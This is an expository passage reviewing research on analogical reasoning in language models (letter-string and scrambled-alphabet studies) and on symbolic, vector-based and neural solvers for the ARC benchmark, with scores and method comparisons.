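Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy tests they tried. The letter-string problems were modelled on Copycat's and used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first letter with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, correcting a misplaced letter, and sorting the letters. Harder problems also included up to three "generalisations", which resemble Hofstadter's slippages. The new string might have doubled letters, run backwards, or contain an x after every letter.

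GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. On a problem that half the students solved, GPT-3 would succeed about 64% of the time. Most of the advantage came from problems with no generalisation. Each generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds but cut the students' odds by only about a third. The types of problem that were hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (correlation 0.7).

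Some problems also switched from letters to words. After seeing abc become abd, GPT-3 had to change "cold cool warm" in the same way, and it did well on many of these. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text. They also noted that GPT-3 did worse when they wrote the problem as a full sentence or left out the introduction "Let's try to complete the pattern", although it stayed within the normal human range.

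The result did not hold for every model of the period. In a replication of the same name, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the original problems to Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model. Like GPT-3, it beat people on a set of number puzzles, but it did not beat them on the letter strings.

### Scrambled alphabets

Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that GPT-3 might have seen such problems in training, since several websites discuss them. They wrote new versions with the alphabet in a random order. Its first nine letters are x y l k w b f z t, and the next nine are n j r q a h v g m.

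They also increased the step between letters from one place to two. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r should change to t n j a, because in this alphabet b is two places after k and a is two places after r.

With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the problems right for four of the six types of transformation. It did about as well as before only at removing repeated letters and sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the string. In contrast, 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well on the new versions as on the originals, although Hodel and West report that Webb had expected people to find the new versions much harder too.

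Hodel and West pointed out that the gap between people and GPT-3 doesn't prove the model can't reason, since adults would beat children on these problems and nobody would conclude that children can't reason. The better evidence is that GPT-3's accuracy collapsed while people's held steady. But the hardest version of the problems changed two things at once, and the check on whether GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet alone was lenient. Hodel and West counted keeping at least 30% of its original accuracy as enough, and GPT-3 fell short of that on predecessor problems.

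Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a more gradual design. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven different alphabets for each number, and also made up alphabets of symbols. They compared three OpenAI models with 263 people recruited online. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

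| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 35 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Three | 26 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet. The models' accuracy dropped as the alphabet became stranger and was lowest with symbols. The harder problems are less informative because people did badly on them too, and accuracy that is already low can't drop much further.

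In the comprehension checks, the models had to name the letter that came next, or before, in the altered alphabet. GPT-4 scored between 97% and 100%, so it had understood the new alphabet. The older models were less reliable. For example, when letters had moved, GPT-3.5 named the preceding letter correctly only 75% of the time.

Lewis and Mitchell also examined samples of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. A solver that finds a different valid rule has still found a relation between the strings, so GPT-3 looks worse on this measure than its accuracy alone suggests.

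Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared four newer models, including GPT-4o, with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. Each problem came in three versions, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet or a made-up list of symbols such as * @ %. According to Lewis and Mitchell's summary, the models did poorly on the altered versions compared with people.

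### Whether counting was the obstacle

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model must convert letters to their positions in the list to solve such a problem, and that language models were known to count badly. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code or what to use it for.

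In an example from the 2024 preprint of the reply, the string q a h v changes to q a h m, and the model must change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position (counting from 0), which gave 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second. It concluded that the last letter moves two places, used code again to apply this to k w b f, and got k w b t.

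GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems. When it could run code, it did about as well as the nearly 200 people in the comparison. When Webb and colleagues told the same system not to run code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step in words helped a little but left it well below people. The preprint reports almost identical results with code for a second scrambled alphabet that was not in Hodel and West's published problems, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

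Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the problems require counting. A solver can see that f comes after b in the scrambled alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed letter strings to involve no arithmetic.

The two sides' findings about GPT-4's basic skills are compatible. Lewis and Mitchell found that it named the next letter almost perfectly. Webb and colleagues found that, for letters up to two places apart, it identified the distance between them only 10.8% of the time. A model can name the next letter by finding the old letter in the prompt and copying the one after it, but measuring a gap requires counting. Trouble with counting is therefore a plausible explanation for failures when the step is two places, but a poor one when the step is one.

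The preprint also lists the errors made by GPT-4 with code. Each kind of problem had 20 examples, half with steps of one place and half with steps of two.

| Kind of change | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter by its successor | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter by its predecessor | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort the letters | 6 |
| Correct a letter that is out of place | 0 |

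The nine errors in extending a sequence support the counting explanation. In all of them the correct step was two places, but GPT-4 used a step of one and didn't run code to check. The bottom row needs a different explanation, because code didn't help at all. In 16 of those 20 cases GPT-4 applied another rule that fitted the example, so the score may reflect the marking more than the model's ability.

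A sorting problem in the preprint shows how easily this happens. The string x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which is its order in the scrambled alphabet. By the same rule, h r q a j should become j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j, and nothing in the problem rules that out.

Whether using code counts as solving the analogy is also debatable. A sceptic could say that GPT-4 translated an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9, and then completed a well-known pattern. Webb and colleagues reply that analogy is for understanding a new problem by mapping it onto a familiar one, and that GPT-4 produced the translation itself. It seems fair to say that the network and the tool together matched relations here, but that the network could not do so reliably alone.

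Counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's results, however. They also tested number puzzles in which the solver fills the blank in a 3×3 array, with no scrambled order to count through. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which went from 81% to 79%. Moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position reduced its score to 48%, while people's scores went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was in nine out of nine trials. A solver that understood the rows and columns should be able to fill the blank in any position.

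Format is probably part of the reason. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. GPT-4 did well when the answer was a continuation and much worse when it wasn't, which makes this a rather good example of pattern completion in the narrow sense. It also shows that one test isn't enough, because GPT-4 would have seemed to be matching relations if it had been tested only with the renamed symbols.

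The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the alphabet failures to difficulty in recalling relevant knowledge, forming abstractions and redescribing the problem. In small models, the problem may be narrower. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, on predecessor problems in the ordinary alphabet, a small Gemma model always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time.

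### Newer models on the scrambled alphabet

All these results come from old models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each, using the six kinds of change from the earlier studies.

| Model | Step of one place | Step of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
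| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% with steps of two places, and four of the five models scored higher. Long and colleagues tested no people themselves and treat that average only as a rough reference.

GPT-5.4's score shows that a language model can solve letter strings outside the familiar alphabet. It fits the counting explanation well, because a reasoning model can write out positions and check them one at a time, which GPT-4 needed code to do reliably. GPT-5.4 also solved more of the one-place problems when it reasoned more, rising from 89% at its lowest effort setting to 99% at its highest, which would be surprising if it were mainly recalling stored answers.

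The other models' results show that not every recent language model has this ability. Correcting a letter that is out of place was still the hardest task for several of them. With steps of two places, Kimi-K3 got 48% of these problems right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues counted only the expected answer as correct, so some answers marked wrong may again have followed another valid rule.

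Their study used a single scrambled alphabet, from a set of problems that had been public for more than two years. That alphabet could have been in a model's training data, in which case the problems would not test the model on an unfamiliar order. A later study could avoid this by using a new order for every problem, because 26 letters can be arranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, far too many for any training set to cover.

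## Analogy engines and other symbolic solvers on ARC

If ARC requires relational matching, a program built for relational matching should do well on it, but hardly anyone has tested this with the best-known analogy engines. Nobody seems to have published an ARC score for Copycat, Metacat or any other program with their architecture. The Santa Fe Institute planned in 2023 to apply these programs' ideas to ARC, but that doesn't seem to have produced a score either. The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) has been used slightly more. In *A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis*, Witt, Dumančić and colleagues (2023) made it one component of BEN, a solver they tested on ARC.

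The rest of BEN is program synthesis, the search for a program that turns every demonstration input into its output. Most *symbolic* solvers, which use explicit objects and rules instead of learned weights, also work this way. They build candidate programs from a domain-specific language, a small set of ready-made operations such as "recolour" or "pick the largest object".

Structure-mapping solved the bar puzzle by pairing the bars of one demonstration with the bars of the other. Program search differs from analogy-making because it can skip this pairing and only has to check whether a candidate program gives the right outputs.

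### The search program that won in 2020

Johan Wind won the first ARC competition, held on the website Kaggle in 2020, with a program usually called icecuber after Wind's username. It solved about 21% of the hidden tasks, with three attempts at each.

Wind wrote a program with a large collection of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and extracting the cells of one colour. The program applies these operations to the demonstration inputs, then to the results, and so on to a fixed depth. It then looks for results that reproduce the demonstration outputs, either alone or layered on top of one another. Finally, it runs the operations that produced those results on the test input, preferring shorter sequences.

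Suppose such a program had operations for splitting a row into bars, picking the largest bar, picking the smallest and copying a colour. The search would eventually find a combination of these that solves the bar puzzle. The finished program would pick out the 3s, the 7s and the 6s, the same bars that structure-mapping pairs with one another. But the search would have found this correspondence by trying "largest" along with the other operations, and a person had already written the comparison of sizes into "largest".

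Symbolic search therefore doesn't fit either explanation of a correct answer very well. It can follow the intended rule without aligning anything, and it has no training data from which to complete patterns. The prior experience it relies on is that of the person who chose the operations.

The search also grows quickly as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10 billion sequences of five. Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*, note that the winning program had more than 7,000 lines of code and still failed on some slight variations of tasks it could solve.

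### Using objects to narrow the search

Later solvers worked with objects instead of whole grids to reduce the search. ARGA, which Yudong Xu, Elias Khalil and Scott Sanner described in 2023, turns each grid into a graph in which nodes represent objects and links record their relative positions. It then searches for rules that combine a filter ("the largest object") with an operation ("take the colour of the linked object"). It compares each input with its output to rule out families of programs. For example, if grey objects never move in the demonstrations, it ignores every program that would move them.

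A related solver, GPAR, treats each demonstration as a planning problem in which the input is the starting state and the output is the goal. It looks for a single plan, which can include loops and conditions, that reaches the goal in every demonstration. Both solvers use relations between objects, but they find rules by search rather than by mapping one demonstration onto another.

ARGA solved 57 of 160 tasks that its developers had selected as suitable for an object-based approach. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) verified 79 solutions by GPAR on the same tasks and reported 87 for their own solver, FairlySymbolic. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these results probably overstate how well the solvers would perform on the whole corpus.

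BEN goes further and aligns each input with its output. It cuts both into parts, and SME pairs the parts in the way that preserves the most shared structure. In a text example from Witt and colleagues, the input is a schedule with two meetings at 13.00, and the output lists the starting times. Either meeting could be the source of either "13.00" in the output, but SME pairs the first with the first and the second with the second because this keeps their order. BEN then searches for a small program for each pair and works out which parts each program should apply to.

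Searching for each object's program separately can greatly reduce the number of candidates. BEN has 11 geometric operations for ARC. If a task needs three objects to change in two steps each, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, possible six-step programs, but three separate searches for two-step programs cover only 3 × 11² = 363. Witt and colleagues report that BEN was competitive with leading ARC solvers of the time while generating 0.2% as many candidate programs. This is good evidence that structure-mapping can reduce the amount of search. It doesn't show that structure-mapping can solve ARC tasks on its own, since BEN still needs the search to find how each object changed.

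### Subtracting and binding vectors

Thoms and colleagues tried to do without the search. Their method comes from word embeddings, in which subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives approximately the numbers for "queen". They trained a neural network to compress a grid into 128 numbers and rebuild the grid from them. If f compresses, g rebuilds, a and b are the input and output of a demonstration, and c is the test input, the predicted answer is

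d = g(f(b) − f(a) + f(c)).

The difference f(b) − f(a) is supposed to represent the rule. When there are several demonstrations, the program either averages their differences or uses the difference from the demonstration whose input is most like the test input.

This is analogy in a fairly pure form, but the program solved only 2% of tasks under ARC's official scoring, even though it was given the correct output size. On the public evaluation tasks, it got about 60% of cells right on average, but only about a third when Thoms and colleagues excluded black cells, which are mostly background. Some errors came from compression, in which the network often lost details such as thin coloured lines.

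The arithmetic is also limited because it adds a fixed difference. That difference can represent "turn red" or "move one cell right", but it can't easily represent "take the colour of the other bar", because the colour to add depends on the test input. Suppose an ideal embedding records the longer bar's colour and the shorter bar's colour. In the first demonstration of the bar puzzle, the difference is "remove colour 3 from the longer bar and add colour 5". In the second, it is "remove colour 7 and add colour 2". Neither difference helps with a test input whose bars are coloured 6 and 4.

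*Binding* is a way round this. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, represent each concept by a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in their experiments. Random lists of this length are almost always very unlike one another. Binding two lists a and b produces a third list, a ⊛ b, whose entry in position k is

Σⱼ aⱼ b₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎,

where positions that run off one end of the list continue from the other. The result resembles neither a nor b, but binding it with the inverse of one of them approximately recovers the other.

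For the second demonstration of the bar puzzle, with its long bar of 7s and its single 2, we could store

m = LONGER ⊛ SEVEN + SHORTER ⊛ TWO.

Simply adding the four lists would not work, because the sum would be the same if the two colours changed places. To find the colour of the shorter bar, we bind m with the inverse of SHORTER:

m ⊛ SHORTER⁻¹ ≈ TWO + LONGER ⊛ SEVEN ⊛ SHORTER⁻¹.

The last term resembles none of the colours, so it acts as noise. Of the ten colour lists, TWO is the closest to the result. The same query on the test input, LONGER ⊛ SIX + SHORTER ⊛ FOUR, gives FOUR. The query refers to a role, "the shorter one", and works whatever colour fills it.

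Joffe and Eliasmith's solver uses binding in a more limited way, to store each object's colour, position and shape. It has six definitions of an object and tries the most promising first. It pairs each output object with the most similar input object, then looks for an operation that changes the property in which the two differ most. It then chooses the smallest set of actions that explains all the demonstrations. For instance, it chooses "move to the top right corner" over "move 5.5 cells across and 1.5 down" if only the first accounts for objects in both demonstrations.

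The solver then has to learn which objects each action applies to. Where the answer isn't obvious, it trains very small neural networks on the demonstrations, leaving out one at a time to check that what they learned generalizes. It trains new networks for each task, so they learn nothing from earlier puzzles.

So the solver both aligns and searches, but it aligns objects mainly by how alike they are. Its rules also treat each input object separately. In one ARC task, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue. A network learned roughly what the short and tall stripes looked like in the demonstrations, but did not compare the stripes within a grid. This is closer to the bar puzzle's rival rule, "at least three cells", than to the intended rule, "longer than". The solver would probably fail the bar puzzle because it cannot give one bar the colour of another.

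### Two solvers from 2026

FairlySymbolic, the solver by Favole and colleagues, has no neural network and searches for a description of the grids and a rule at the same time. This joint search fits the weaker version of Chalmers and colleagues' argument against ready-made descriptions. Each candidate solution has a *parser*, which divides the grid into objects and records their relations; a program, which changes those objects; and a *projector*, which draws the result as a grid. If a candidate's parser merges two shapes that need to move separately, the search can replace that candidate with one that has a different parser.

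The search imitates evolution. It keeps the best of 40 candidates, makes random changes to others, and combines parts of pairs of candidates. This works only if the solver can tell which of two wrong answers is closer to being right. FairlySymbolic measures the distance from the correct grid as

d = dₒ + 0.3 dₚ,

where dₚ reflects the number of wrong cells and dₒ combines errors in the number, position, colour and shape of the objects. To calculate dₒ, it pairs the objects in the two grids by how much they overlap. This is a kind of alignment, but it doesn't depend on relations.

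The evolved programs can be short. In one task, coloured dots scattered around a grey bar have to slide to the bar and turn grey. The program for this task identifies the bar as the largest object and uses only two rules. The first slides every other object towards the largest one until something blocks it, and the second then turns all the objects grey.

AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also evolves programs without a neural network. It favors programs that compress the demonstrations well, meaning short programs that make few errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. The system produces a range of answers with estimated probabilities.

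The table gives each solver's method and its score. The test sets differ, so only some of the scores are comparable.

| Solver | Method | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | Search | Hidden tasks of 2020 | 21% |
| Thoms and colleagues | Vector analogy | ARC-AGI-1, official scoring | 2% |
| Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025 | Alignment and search | ARC-AGI-1 public training | 10.8% |
| | | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 3.0% |
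| FairlySymbolic | Search | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 27.5% |
| | | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation | 2.5% |
| AlexNot | Search | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation | 13.3% |

*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) presents a later version of the vector solver that raised the two scores to 13.5% and 3.5%. FairlySymbolic did far better on the same evaluation tasks, but it has 55 types of action, whereas the 2025 vector solver had 11 operations, so the result doesn't show that alignment is a poor method. A fair comparison would give two solvers the same operations and let only one of them align.

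All these scores are low compared with those of the best neural systems. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural network entry that won the previous year's competition. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, against 87% for Frieder's coding agents.

### Where the solvers go wrong

Finding the objects is part of the difficulty. The 2025 vector solver scored 83.1% on 1D-ARC, a set of one-row puzzles much like the bar puzzle, whose objects are usually easy to identify. In two dimensions, objects can overlap, touch at a corner, enclose one another or have several colours. The vector solver can't represent multicoloured objects. However, the rules in 1D-ARC are also simpler, so we can't attribute the whole difference to finding the objects.

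Favole and colleagues' results are more informative about missing operations. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept, to find out what their solver couldn't do, and then added features until it could solve nearly all of them. This raised its score on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks from 73 to 110 out of 400. They hadn't been working on those tasks, so the new operations were useful beyond the puzzles that had prompted them. But its score on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks stayed at 3 out of 120.

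One of the failures suggests why. In that task, a grey region serves as a colour key, and the arrangement of marks inside it shows which colour each object elsewhere in the grid should have. FairlySymbolic found a program that reproduced both demonstrations through a series of selections and recolourings, without using the key. The solver has no direct way to represent "this mark stands for that object". Analogy engines are designed to find this kind of correspondence between two arrangements, which seems the best argument for putting one inside an ARC solver.

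More search time helped little. When Favole and colleagues raised the limit from 14 minutes per task to 64, the number of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks solved rose from 103 to 110. On ARC-AGI-2, the solver found programs that fitted the demonstrations of ten tasks instead of seven, but still solved only three. How the solver searched mattered more. With two minutes per task, the full method solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, while generating programs at random and then refining them solved 107.

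A program that fits all the demonstrations may still fail the test, because several programs can fit them and produce different test outputs. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Favole and colleagues counted how often a program that fitted every demonstration led to a correct answer.

| Rules in the program | Tasks fitted that were also solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 64% |
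| 4 or more | 47% |

Longer programs may do worse because they belong to harder tasks. But there are also many more long programs than short ones, so more of them will fit the demonstrations by accident. In one task the solver learned to extend lines from isolated cells until they hit something. This worked in all four demonstrations, but the test input had extra cells in the lines' path, and the program connected things it should have left apart. People presumably avoid many such mistakes because some rules seem more natural to them, and a preference for short programs captures that only roughly.

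### A language model as Copycat's concept network

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents ConceptSIR, a system that replaces Copycat's Slipnet with a language model. People had to enter Copycat's concepts and slippages by hand, whereas a language model has already learned a huge number of related concepts from text.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on ARCANA, their own set of 200 tasks in ARC's format, based on familiar things such as melting ice, pulleys, candles and cats. In one task, ice melts where it touches hot water, and both become cold water. The cold water has to fill as many cells as the ice and hot water did together. They argue that ARC mostly tests "near" analogies between grids that look alike, while ARCANA tests "far" ones between a grid and something in the world. They found only two tasks with a similarly clear real-world interpretation among the public tasks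 of the first two ARC editions. If they are right, ARC seldom requires far analogies like the one that led Hofstadter from a list of word fragments to a Danish pier.

Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, of which 58% were exactly right. Of the tasks, 93.5% were solved by at least two people. GPT-5.2, the best of the four language models tested, solved 48% of the tasks at least once in twelve attempts, but only 17% of its individual answers were right. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the gap may well be smaller now.

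The participants also described what each puzzle reminded them of. One author judged whether each description was suitable, and people who gave suitable ones were more likely to produce the right grid (correlation 0.39). This is consistent with analogy helping them, but they could write the description after solving the puzzle, so some may have found the rule before the comparison. A far analogy isn't always necessary. For example, a task based on Kepler's second law (the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times) can be solved by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same, though only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

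ConceptSIR works as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro suggests what the puzzle might represent, considering its colours, shapes, movements and overall appearance.
2. A further prompt asks for related concepts. This is the counterpart of slippage.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a program for each idea, and the system runs it on the demonstrations.
4. If a program fails, the models revise the code, add a detail to the concept or change to another concept.
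5. Once a program fits, a model checks whether its answer to the test looks natural to a person.

In a puzzle about beads falling into a container, the first idea left out that beads pile up. The revision step added this, and GPT-5.2 then wrote two correct programs. Without ConceptSIR, GPT-5.2 had solved the puzzle once in twelve attempts. The final check is meant to deal with rules that fit the demonstrations by accident. In a puzzle about burning candles, for example, some programs reproduced every demonstration but erased part of a candle in the test.

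ConceptSIR solved 9 of 17 tasks, which Chen and colleagues had sampled to favor those that were hard for language models. The result is encouraging but provides little evidence about the effect of slippage. In the earlier test the models had to write out the grid directly, whereas in ConceptSIR they could write code, run it and correct their errors. That difference alone might explain the improvement. Isolating the effect of slippage would require running the same system without the second step and with the same number of attempts.

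ConceptSIR also resembles Copycat only loosely. It prompts for related ideas in words and then searches for a program. Unlike Copycat, it has no separate step that aligns the parts of two situations, so any such matching happens inside the language models.

### Cheap, readable and short of money

Defenders of symbolic solvers usually argue that a low score can still be impressive if the solver costs almost nothing to run. AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of CPU time per task, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035, so all 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 cost less than half a cent. They say its score is on a par with those of the top three entries on the private tasks in 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The two sets of tasks are different, but a cost difference that large would remain even after a considerable correction.

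Chollet's definition of intelligence gives this argument some support. It measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires a skill, and AlexNot learns each rule from the demonstrations without training on millions of puzzles. But the definition also accounts for prior knowledge, which includes the operations that people write into a solver.

Readability seems to me a stronger argument than price, or at least a more relevant one here.

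We can read a symbolic solver's rule and check whether it is the intended one. Favole and colleagues, for example, could see from FairlySymbolic's program that it ignored the colour key. Discovering the same thing about a network that outputs only a grid takes carefully designed tests. Symbolic solvers have less of an advantage over coding agents such as Frieder's, which also express their rules as programs, although the reasoning behind those programs still happens inside a network.

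These solvers have probably had far less money and computing power behind them than language models, so it would be unfair to treat their scores as the limit of the approach. Computing power during the test is unlikely to be the main obstacle, though, since FairlySymbolic gained so little from extra time and Frieder's agents ran within the competition's limit of twelve hours on four graphics processors. But those agents started from a language model whose training had cost far more than any of these symbolic projects.

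Spending more on programmers might help more. Favole and colleagues' additions raised their ARC-AGI-1 evaluation score by half, and they think further work on the operations could nearly solve that edition. For ARC-AGI-2, they expect to need a solver that builds its own library of reusable operations. Without one, someone would still have to write each new concept, as in Copycat. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and favour systems that combine symbolic reasoning with neural networks over a return to purely symbolic AI.

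## Neural networks on ARC: methods and scores

Symbolic solvers fail mainly on tasks that need an operation nobody has programmed. A neural network learns its operations in training, and the best networks now solve more than 90% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Developers have used four methods, often in combination, which differ in how explicitly the network's output describes the rule being applied.

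### Answering directly or writing a program

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu et al., 2024) compares two ways for a network to answer. In *transduction*, the network reads the demonstrations and the test input and writes the output grid directly. In *induction*, it writes a program, which the computer runs on the test input only if the program reproduces every demonstration output. On the bar puzzle, a transductive network would write 4 4 0 4 4 4, while an inductive one would write a few lines of Python that find the two bars, compare their lengths and repaint the longer one.

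If D stands for the demonstrations and x for the test input, transduction gives

ŷ = arg max P(y | D, x).

Induction samples programs f from P(f | D, x), keeps those with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every demonstration i, and answers with f(x) for one of those programs.

Li and colleagues started both solvers from the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained them on the same puzzles, so that any difference would come from the method. The puzzles came from 100 hand-written "seeds", each with an English explanation, a function that solved one ARC training task, and a function that generated new inputs for it. A larger language model recombined the explanations and wrote code for the new ones, which produced 100,000 puzzles in the main comparison.

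On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, induction solved 19% and transduction 15%, and each method failed on most of the tasks the other solved. Retraining from different random weights hardly changed which tasks each method could solve, so the difference wasn't due to chance. Induction did better at exact computation and at combining several concepts, and transduction did better on concepts that depended on rough perception. Li and colleagues raised the score to 26.5% by trying induction first and using transduction only when no program fitted the demonstrations. This order makes sense because a program can be checked against the demonstrations, while a directly written grid can't.

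*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) later reported a different result with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model solved 93 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 when it wrote the grids directly, but at most 68 when it had to write programs from a set of 91 grid operations. The direct method used more model calls, and programs in ordinary Python did somewhat better than those limited to the 91 operations. Even so, the direct method solved 21 tasks that no version of the program method did.

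Gemini 3.5 Flash's "direct" answers may involve a good deal of induction without code, so this result supports transduction less clearly than it appears to. As a reasoning model, it can state a rule in words and try it on the demonstrations before it writes the grid. Li and colleagues' transductive network had no such chain of reasoning.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training produced the first large jump in scores. The best result on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition, according to ARC Prize (2024). The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% on the private tasks. (The team with 55.5% did not publish its code, so it could not win.) Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, summarise the ARChitects' method and related work. In outline, solvers of this kind work as follows:

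1. Before the competition, developers train a language model on many ARC-style puzzles to write output grids as text.
2. When a new task arrives, the software turns its demonstrations into practice puzzles. It hides the output of one demonstration, keeps the others as examples, and makes extra copies by rotating, mirroring or recolouring all the grids together.
3. The network trains briefly on these practice puzzles, which fits its weights to this one task.
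4. The network writes several candidate answers to the real test input.
5. The software shows the network the task in several rotated or mirrored versions and prefers the candidate that stays likely in all of them.

The two demonstrations of the bar puzzle provide thousands of variations for the second step. They use four colours besides the background, so there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to recolour them, or 6,048 with mirroring. In every variation, the longer bar takes the colour of the shorter one, but the colours and the side of the longer bar vary. Weights that respond to length will therefore reduce the errors more than weights that respond to a particular colour.

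But the copies can't eliminate every wrong rule. Recolouring and mirroring don't change the bars' lengths, so the wrong rule "any bar of three or more cells takes the colour of the other" also fits all 6,048 versions.

For the fourth step, the ARChitects used a search that extends each partial grid one symbol at a time and drops it once its total probability falls below a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, the search can return at most ten complete grids, because the probabilities of different grids can't add up to more than 1. The fifth step can multiply each candidate's probabilities from the different versions. A candidate with a probability of 0.5 in each of two versions scores 0.25, which ranks it above one with 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second, which scores 0.08.

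Training on thousands of recoloured copies makes renaming the colours a less informative test, because the network will probably pass it whatever it has learned. Relational matching requires ignoring colour, and how the network came to do so doesn't seem to matter. But passing the test doesn't show whether the network can handle changes that the copies didn't include, such as new lengths.

NVARC, the 2025 winner, followed the same design with a language model of up to 4 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 3.26 million examples, many of them copies of generated puzzles. At test time it leaves each table of trained weights W alone and learns a small correction,

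W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are much narrower tables. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, NVARC's setting leaves about 1 million numbers to adjust instead of 4 million. It learns a separate correction for each task. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give its score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks as 24.03%, at a cost of $0.20 per task.

### Small networks that never read any text

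Some researchers asked how much a network could do without a language model underneath. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million weights, less than a thousandth of Llama-3.1-8B's. It keeps a current answer y and a separate list of numbers z, which serves as scratch space. Given the puzzle x, it repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times over, then y ← f(y, z).

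The model uses the same small network, f, for both jobs, and its answer is the value of y after up to 16 rounds. It solved 45% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. A streamlined version in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) solved 50.0% and 8.3%, respectively.

Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer (the type of network that most language models use) in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network trains on the public training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks together, with the test outputs hidden. Each puzzle is identified by its own list of learned numbers, so the network can apply what it learns about symmetry, for example, to many puzzles while keeping their rules separate. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the grids as images instead of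 text and reached 60.4% with a vision network. They also trained it only on ARC data, with further training on each new task.

These results suggest that networks can do well on ARC without training on most of the internet. But the networks do train on related tasks, since the public tasks share many concepts with the evaluation tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* also included ConceptARC in its training data, as the original model had, and trained for 100,000 passes over the data.

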